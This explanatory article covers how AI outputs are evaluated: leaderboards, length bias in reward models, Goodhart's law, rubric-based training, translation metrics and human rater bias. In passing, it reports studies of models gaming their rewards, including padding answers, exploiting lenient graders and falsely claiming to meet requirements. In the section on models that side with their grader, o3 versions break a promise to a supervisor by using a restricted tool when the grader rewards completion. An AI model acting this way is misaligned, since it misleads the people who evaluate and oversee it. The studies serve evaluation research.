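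Correctness needed a different solution, because a regression on votes can't recover information that voters didn't have. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. Since July 2026, Arena has offered a ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the claims in each answer. Arena labelled more than two million claims for it and gives accuracy a default weight of 25%. But visitors have to turn this option on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains, so many probably never see the combined ranking.

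At the end of July, Arena also introduced automatic scores for new models, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The scores come from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of votes to predict how much people will like an answer. Arena uses these predictions as votes until enough people have voted. For models released after the training data ended, the automatic and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98, and the reward model picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over ten points apart. Arena labels the scores as automatic and replaces them later, which limits the damage from a mistake. But the evidence again comes from real models built to answer questions, so it doesn't show how the system would score an entrant designed to fool it.

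### Reward models that penalise length

Companies also use reward models to train chatbots and to choose the best of several answers, so a bias in a reward model can affect what users read as well as where a model ranks. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open reward models still had a length bias. It used school maths problems with three answers to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded.

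| Reward model | Short correct answer preferred | Padded correct answer preferred | Short, after the fix | Padded, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

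DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, is biased toward longer answers. It couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually ranked padded answers higher. The four newer models have the opposite bias, apparently because their developers overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for long answers. AllenAI's model ranked a wrong answer above a padded correct one 44% of the time. The rewriting may have introduced a few errors into the padded answers, which would exaggerate the penalty. But three of the four newer models did much better on the same answers after the fix, so errors can't explain most of the penalty.

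The fix works inside the reward model, which represents each answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for padded correct answers and for short correct answers, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that roughly represents length. Without retraining the model, they removed the part of each answer's list that lay along this direction and had the model score what was left.

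The gap between short and padded answers shrank from 25 points to 6 for AllenAI's model and from 14 to 3 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa lost its preference for long answers, but its accuracy was then close to chance because removing the bias didn't supply the knowledge it lacked.

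These gaps come from answers padded on purpose. In a more realistic test, each reward model chose the best of 64 ordinary answers to a maths problem. The fix raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the other four models' accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Among ordinary answers to a single problem, the newer models' scores barely correlated with length, so there was little to correct.

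Fein and colleagues also tried an earlier method that estimates the effect of length across all answers and subtracts it from the scores. For all AlpacaEval answers together, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. They see a similar limitation in length-controlled AlpacaEval, which also learns its adjustment across many requests. A team that uses a reward model to choose between answers should therefore check for length bias among answers to the same request, because an overall correlation near zero can hide it.

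## Training a model against a checklist score

Training a model on an automatic score, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with code-checked instructions, selects for high scores much more strongly than ranking existing models does. A score that tracked quality well before training may then stop tracking it.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which applies his idea to language models, gives the usual modern wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

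In an invented example, a shop scores its bots' answers by counting how many facts they mention from a list, such as the return deadline and the postal address. Before the shop trains any bot on this score, the bots that mention more facts probably know the policy better, so the score tracks quality. Once the shop trains on it, a bot can raise its score by learning the policy or by reciting the whole list in reply to every question. None of the original bots recited the whole list every time, so their results give no evidence about how good such answers are.

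*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the mathematics by treating a score as quality plus an error. Choosing the highest scores therefore selects for both high quality and large errors that inflate the score. Raising the score further still helps if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. Otherwise, when extreme errors are more common, the top scores come mostly from error, and raising the score further becomes useless or harmful.

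A metric can also lose its validity without anyone cheating. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, found that the index's rank correlation with awards in physics fell from 0.34 in 2010 to zero in 2019. They link the fall to changes in authorship. Highly cited physicists averaged 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, and the index gives every coauthor full credit. Universities use the h-index in hiring, but the study doesn't show that this caused the change.

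### What counts as reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the score that training raises. Reward hacking means raising an imperfect reward in a way that makes the model worse at what its developers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce true performance, and they proved that hardly any imperfect reward meets this condition.

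*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a more practical test for reward hacking. Hacking occurs when a reward correlates with the true goal in ordinary behaviour, but training on it leaves true performance worse than before. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, but when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, commutes became longer.

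In an extreme case, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a small open model on legal questions with a very crude reward for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the software stopped every response at 256 tokens, and the answer had to come on the last line. The share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Missing answers caused almost all of the drop in accuracy, so the model may have known as much law as before.

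### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric written for each question is a more serious attempt to describe a good answer than a count of legal jargon. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well rubrics hold up when developers train models on them. The researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind one of Arena's competitors.

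Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is:

(weights of desirable criteria met + sizes of the weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sizes of all the weights added together)

Suppose someone asks a model how to treat a minor burn and gets this answer: "Cool it under running water, and see a doctor if it's on your face. Don't use butter. Burst any blisters."

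| Criterion | Weight | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends ice or butter | −4 | Not met | Not met |

The strict grader gives (3 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 0.64. The lenient grader overlooks the missing 20-minute cooling time and gives (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 1.00. Neither deducts points for the advice to burst blisters, which could cause an infection, because no criterion mentions blisters. Even a stricter grader wouldn't penalize that advice without a better rubric.

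### The graders and the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The strong grader costs much more to run, which is one reason developers often choose weak ones.

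A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers used its grades only to check the training, never to reward the model being trained.

On answers from before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were generous. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%. Generous errors are the ones training can exploit, because they reward an answer for something it doesn't do.

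The weak grader looked better when its judgments were compared with those of human experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. On an agreement score that gives passes and fails equal weight, it got about 75 out of 100, while the strong grader and the panel members each got about 80. A developer who saw only this comparison might reasonably have chosen the weak grader because it was cheaper.

### The exploitation rate

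To find out how much of the model's apparent progress was real, the researchers tested it on 300 prompts in each field every 25 training steps. A criterion was newly credited if the training grader accepted it after rejecting it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. If the grader newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and all three judges reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

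| Field | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, end of training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak grader, most newly credited criteria were therefore false gains by the end. The strong grader's rate stayed much lower and showed no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical test of the weak grader with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

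The rate probably misses some false gains, because the whole panel has to reject a criterion for it to count. But chance, rather than growing exploitation, may explain part of the rate's rise. The model writes new answers for every check, so some criteria are newly credited by luck, and these would make up a larger share of new credits as real progress slows.

The panel's own scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak grader, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak grader's scores kept rising. The panel still scored the model higher than before training, so the run doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

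*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper decline in science. The researchers trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate test questions. In science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. In medicine, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Several of the researchers also work at Scale AI, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but the models and the judge were different.

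### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The answers and the first two criteria in the table are invented. The last criterion is shortened from one in the study.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that a grader might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | Lists three symptoms of dehydration | "Look out for thirst and dark urine." |
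| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why ice is bad for burns | "Don't put ice on a burn." |
| Topical match | 29.4% | Says that plasma increases more than red blood cells in pregnancy | "Pregnancy changes the blood." |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this reflects basic limits of grading with rubrics. However, AI models also wrote and sorted the descriptions of the errors, which may have made the two graders look more alike than they were.

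Some of the errors look preventable. Splitting "names the drug and gives the dose" into two criteria would stop a grader from giving full credit to an answer that does only one, although the researchers didn't test this.

The researchers also tested a way to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. The model being trained writes answers while shown the rubric, and software compares the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. With the weak graders, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. This could keep a developer from training too long, but it would not reveal that the rubric was incomplete.

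### When a better grader doesn't help

The strong grader reduced false credit but didn't prevent the medical model's answers from getting worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

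The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

If these overall ratings are right, this is reward hacking even by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The same thing happened in all four main runs, but the overall rating fell much less with the strong grader. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong grader and 1.65 with the weak one.

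The average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria that check for errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

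When the answer to a given prompt got longer during training, it tended to meet more of the content criteria (a correlation of 0.53). Length had no such link with the criteria on errors and unwanted content. Meeting more content criteria was also associated with more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The trained model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

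This evidence is only correlational. The researchers did not train a model on rubrics with more weight on errors or brevity, which would have tested whether the balance of criteria caused the growth. They also ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

The ratings without the rubric also have a weakness, because they may undervalue long answers. AI judges have often favoured long answers, but these judges had instructions to mark down padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. Their scale for factual correctness also counted false claims instead of measuring the share of claims that were false, so a longer answer could lose points even if its sentences were just as accurate on average. A patient reading the longer answer would still have more false claims to deal with. But people might have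 valued the extra detail more than these judges did, and the study didn't ask patients or doctors to compare the answers.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got closer to showing cause and effect by adding known biases to a grader. Their ordinary grader scored each answer against a rubric, and a second grader added a bonus if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of four biases, in medicine and in general instruction following.

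The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. In medicine, training without a planted bias raised its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. On general instructions, the model started exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 steps, but took 478 steps to start exploiting the one for self-praise. The words already appeared slightly more often in good answers, while self-praise appeared less often in them. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that would do damage later.

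Models can also learn to praise their own work when nobody has planted a bias. After training on one kind of rubric reward, a model in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ended 133 of its 541 IFEval responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those endings claimed that the response met the requirements. Before training, it wrote ten such endings, one of which claimed compliance. The trained model failed 63% of the instructions on capital letters. Models trained on other rubric rewards rarely behaved this way, so the problem depends on the details of the grading.

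### The case for rubrics

Rubrics make it possible to train on medical advice and other tasks where code can't check the answer. Even the flawed rubrics in the Scale AI study brought real gains on some measures. With the strong grader, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.319 by step 350 and then stayed almost level, ending at 0.316. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain.

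HealthBench was not part of the training, so the result shows that the model learned something it could use elsewhere. But criteria that reward content also carry about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, so the test may miss some of the same flaws as the training rubrics. When the panel models judged answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, they still narrowly preferred the original model, whose average overall rating was 4.64, compared with 4.41 for the trained model.

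Anyone can read a rubric and see what it leaves out, which isn't possible with a reward model that gives only a number. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used rubrics that explicitly rewarded clarity and conciseness to choose the better answers for training. The resulting model won 42.8% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and 42.2% after the correction for length, so long answers contributed little to its win rate.

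Training on rubrics does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that a small model's test answers became 33% shorter during training, while the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Developers can also penalise length directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length stayed stable with such a penalty and grew uncontrollably without it.

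Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of its criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while a generally better answer still tends to score well. In science, this raised the stronger judge's average late-training score for the 8-billion-parameter model from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the complementary approach of repairing faults in a rubric before training starts.

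### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward and act on that, even against the wishes of its users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

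Two copies of each version were trained on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted tasks completed at any cost. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor not to use a restricted tool.

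| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. OpenAI did not release these versions, so the figures don't show how often the finished o3 would break a promise.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can hack a reward out of habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests, without knowing what the grader rewards, whereas a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns a reward. A high score on an honesty test is then weak evidence of how the reward-seeking model will behave when it thinks nobody is grading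 it.

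## Checking a cheap metric against human ratings

Developers can check whether a simple metric tracks quality by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same outputs. Machine translation researchers have made such comparisons for more than twenty years, so their field has the longest record of how a metric can do well in a comparison and still be misleading.

### BLEU's first test

Human evaluations of translation software used to take weeks or months, too long for developers who changed their systems daily. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic substitute in *BLEU* (2002). The metric measures the share of a translation's words, and of its two- to four-word phrases, that also appear in professional translations of the same text.

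BLEU has two corrections that keep some absurd translations from scoring well. The first limits the credit for a repeated word to the number of times it appears in a reference. Every word of "the the the the the the the" appears in the reference "The cat is on the mat", but "the" appears there only twice, so the translation scores 2/7 for single words. The second correction penalizes short translations such as "of the", which would otherwise score perfectly against any reference containing that phrase. BLEU multiplies the score of a translation shorter than the reference by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation. With a 16-word reference, the factor for "of the" is e⁻⁷, or about 0.001.

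To test BLEU, the researchers collected five sets of English translations of Chinese news, three from commercial software and two from people. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated a sample of the sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU's Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.99 with the native English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the native Chinese speakers' ratings.

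Each correlation came from only five points. The two people also scored far higher on BLEU (0.19 and 0.26) than the software did (0.05 to 0.09), so any metric that separated the people from the software would have correlated highly with the human ratings.

### A winner in sixth place

By 2006, translation teams were tuning their systems to raise BLEU, and often reported higher scores without showing any translations. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn objected to this in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*. In a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU.

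One of its sentences shows why. In the reference, a man called Kharazi "would boycott" a conference, and in the entry he "will not attend". Two judges gave this sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning. A rival's version left out the boycott and got 3 and 2, although it matched about as many words and phrases in the references.

BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in ratings for meaning across seven entries, but 87% when the winning entry was excluded. English speakers had edited the software's output for that entry, while the other six came from fully automatic systems of the same type. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that BLEU might be valid only for comparing similar systems.

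They also showed that BLEU is barely sensitive to the order of phrases. One translation, about a prisoner's flight to Miami, could be cut wherever two adjacent words did not appear together in any reference, and the pieces could be rearranged in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score. One of the rearranged versions began "which will he was, when taken". An ordinary system was unlikely to produce that sentence, but a system trained to exploit BLEU might.

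### How one terrible system inflates a correlation

A very bad system can make a metric look much better than it is. In this invented example, people and a metric both score five translation systems out of 100:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 |
| B | 71 | 33 |
| C | 72 | 30 |
| D | 73 | 32 |
| E | 30 | 10 |

Among the first four systems, the Pearson correlation is exactly 0, so the metric can't help anyone choose between them. Adding System E raises it to 0.99. The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, rises only to 0.5.

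In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that a few very weak systems had inflated some metrics' correlations with human scores in the 2019 results of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also tests metrics. For English–German translation, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 across 22 systems but fell to 0.81 without the two worst. The correlation of another metric, YiSi-2, fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

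Leaving out the worst systems can raise a correlation as well as lower it. For Gujarati–English, removing one such system raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.83 to 0.97, because the metrics had scored it too high. That error is evidence about the metrics, so a team should report the correlation both with and without outliers.

### Ranking systems and judging single passages

AI judges are now among the best metrics for ranking translation systems, but they can be poor at judging single passages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics and judges with human ratings. The table gives each evaluator's average accuracy over 14 language pairs. Accuracy is how often the evaluator ordered two systems, or two translations of the same passage, as people did.

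| Evaluator | What it reads | Pairs of systems | Pairs of single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Original and translation | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4 | Original and translation | 83.9% | 35.2% |
| YiSi-1 | Translation and reference | 79.5% | 55.8% |
| BLEU | Translation and reference | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| COMET-22 | All three | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 57.3% | 49.4% |

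The accuracy for single passages also depends on recognising ties, so guessing wouldn't necessarily give 50%, and Sentinel-cand is a better baseline. It scores a translation without using the original text or a reference, so it can't measure accuracy, yet it did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on single passages. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that older metrics did so well there. They suggest that the unusually long, difficult passages and the wider range of languages may have contributed.

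Training systems on a metric also made it less valid for comparing them. When the organisers left out translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics, COMET-22's accuracy score for ranking the remaining systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while GPT-4.1's score barely changed. A team that has trained a model on one metric should therefore test it with another.

Some evaluators also missed complete failures. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, an error that a few lines of code could have caught. Human raters gave such translations less than 10 out of 100. The researchers used an F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, to measure how well each evaluator detected these failures. A second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and BLEU 18%.

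A small difference between two systems' scores can be repeatable even if people would not notice it. A gap of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant when the researchers resampled the test passages. But the gap had to reach 3.0 points to give 80% confidence that people would also see a significant difference.

Smaller judges have improved since. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters match human rankings of systems better than older trained metrics do. The 2026 WMT findings, as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". A company may therefore be able to rank its systems without sending private documents to an outside provider.

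### Why averaging helps and when it doesn't

BLEU's designers expected its scores for individual sentences to be wrong at times. For example, it penalises "East Asian economy" if every reference translation uses "economy of East Asia". They argued that such errors cancel out over a large test set.

Suppose version B of a bot is slightly better than version A. An AI judge scores B an average of 2 points higher, but the gap varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, B scores higher on about 58% of single requests. Over 100 requests, the standard deviation of the average gap is 10/√100 = 1 point, so B has the higher average score about 98% of the time.

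Now suppose the judge also gives A a 3-point bonus on every request for its chatty tone. The average gap becomes 1 point in A's favour. A will score higher in about 84% of tests with 100 requests and more than 99.9% of tests with 1,000. Averaging over more requests reduces random errors but leaves a constant bias unchanged, so the bias is more likely to decide the result.

In an early test of AI judges, *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai et al., 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of two groups of crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.66 for individual answers, but 0.90 and 0.85 for averages over whole datasets. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a team that plans to withhold individual answers.

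### A procedure for testing a metric

If the shop with the 30-day returns policy wants to use an AI judge's scores, it should first choose the decision they will inform, because that decision determines what to measure.

| Decision | What to compare | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between bot versions | Average scores of many versions | Share of pairs that people and the judge order alike |
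| Hold back bad answers | Scores of single answers | Bad answers caught and good ones wrongly held |
| Estimate average quality | Scores of single answers | Pearson correlation with ratings |

Next, the shop should draw a random sample of real customer requests. Test questions written in the office are often tidier, and similarity metrics mostly did worse on real requests in the study with 2,976 raters. If complaints about refunds are rare but costly, the shop can sample more of them and give each one less weight in the average.

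Raters shouldn't know which version wrote an answer or what score the judge gave it. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, also recommend shuffling the order of the answers, because people's first impressions affect their later ratings. Shuffling also helps hide which version is which, because raters might recognize Version A if it always appeared on the left.

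Several people should rate each answer, since even one person may rate the same thing differently a second time. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again soon afterward. Ratings in the middle of the scale changed the most. In HELM Instruct, two ratings of an answer cost $0.76 before platform fees. At that price, getting three ratings for each of 200 answers would cost $228.

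The shop should then measure how well the raters agree. Low agreement often means that the instructions are unclear. Even with a question like "Is there a dog in this image?", people wonder whether a cartoon or half a dog counts. Elangovan and colleagues suggest having experts rate a few items independently, then revising the instructions until the experts mostly agree.

Agreement also limits how high a metric's correlation can be. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

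R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Even a metric that perfectly predicted the true average opinion could have a correlation of at most √R with the observed ratings, where R is the reliability of the averaged ratings. If the correlation between individual raters, ρ, is 0.5, this maximum is 0.71 with one rater per answer, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with nine. A correlation of 0.65 is therefore impressive with one rater but less so with nine.

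The shop also needs to know whether the judge is mostly measuring length. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among answers of equal length:

partial r = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the judge's correlation with the raters, a is the judge's correlation with length, and b is the raters' correlation with length. If r is 0.5, a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.14. Word count would then predict the ratings better than the judge does, since its correlation with them is 0.6. But a low partial correlation doesn't prove the judge wrong, since longer answers are sometimes better.

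After choosing a judge and its prompt, the shop should test them on answers from a model it didn't use to choose them. A metric can badly misjudge a new kind of output, as happened with the human-edited entry of 2005.

Finally, the shop should give the judge some deliberately bad answers, such as a polite reply with the wrong deadline, a fluent answer to a different question, and a correct answer padded to three times its length. It should also try giving the same fixed reply to every request, since a fixed reply won top scores on AlpacaEval. The judge should score all of these below ordinary good answers.

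### How many ratings are enough

A correlation from a small sample is very imprecise. To calculate an interval, statisticians usually convert r to a scale on which its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.5 from 100 answers, Fisher's z is 0.549, with a standard error of 0.102. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.350 to 0.748, which converts back to correlations of 0.34 to 0.63, so the metric could be weak or fairly good.

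With 25 answers, the interval would be 0.13 to 0.75, and with 400 it would be 0.42 to 0.57. These intervals assume independent answers. Ten answers to each of ten questions contain less information than answers to 100 different questions.

When a team tests how well a metric ranks systems, n is the number of systems, not the number of sentences they translated. This formula gives an interval of about 0.51 to 0.997 for BLEU's correlation of 0.96 across five systems. The formula is rough for so few points, but the wide interval shows that the first test could establish little about other systems.

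### Two repeatable judges

A small study from September 2026 shows why a team should compare a judge model's scores with human ratings even when the model scores consistently. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models grade 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people graded the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
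| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was a more repeatable judge than Qwen but had larger errors. Its high scores alone don't explain its low correlation, because subtracting 23 points from every score would leave the correlation at 0.275. Length doesn't explain it either, since the partial correlations controlling for length were 0.265 for LLaMA and 0.364 for Qwen.

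The judges agreed with each other (correlation 0.531) more than with human raters. A team that used a second judge to check the first would have been overconfident in the first judge's ratings.

Averages over all the questions also hid large differences between subjects. The correlations with human ratings were 0.592 for LLaMA and 0.678 for Qwen on factual questions, but 0.026 and 0.506 in mathematics. These figures are imprecise because each subject had only 60 answers, but LLaMA's maths scores appear to be nearly useless.

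The study is weak evidence about current judges or current bots. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model from 2019, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. Tiwari also doesn't state the judges' temperature, and high repeatability would be unsurprising at temperature zero.

The nine raters agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. In HELM Instruct, the highest correlation between any two evaluators, human or AI, was 0.72. Perhaps the nine raters found it easy to agree on very bad answers. By the formula above, their average rating has a reliability of 0.996, so random disagreement among them can't explain the judges' low correlations, though the raters could still share a mistake.

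### When raters share a bias

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that an assertive tone makes people less likely to notice factual errors. Several models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others.

Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers marked factual errors at a lower rate than the researchers did, by about 5 percentage points for cautious texts, 16 for texts with no instruction about tone, and 22 for assertive ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased, since they were testing their own hypothesis. They also excluded refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% when models had to sound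 cautious.

Assertive texts also got higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may have liked the tone, or better texts may have sounded more confident. In a separate test, factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals did.

Raters also let one fault in an answer affect how they judge its other qualities. When the researchers showed raters an answer to the wrong question, the raters correctly marked it down for relevance but also reported more factual errors in it, even though the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the question.

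Adding more raters would reduce random disagreement but not these shared biases. An AI judge that also trusted a confident tone might correlate better with the ratings than one that checked the facts. A company that chose between them by correlation could pick the worse fact-checker.

For this reason, Elangovan and colleagues recommend dividing an answer into separate factual claims and having people check each one. They found that nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to assess factual correctness or completeness. Rating scales are better suited to questions such as how pleasant a text is to read.

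Sometimes a team can measure the result it cares about instead of asking people for their opinions. Elangovan and colleagues describe an old experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. A company whose bot drafts emails could likewise measure how long employees take to send a finished message.

### Making human ratings go further

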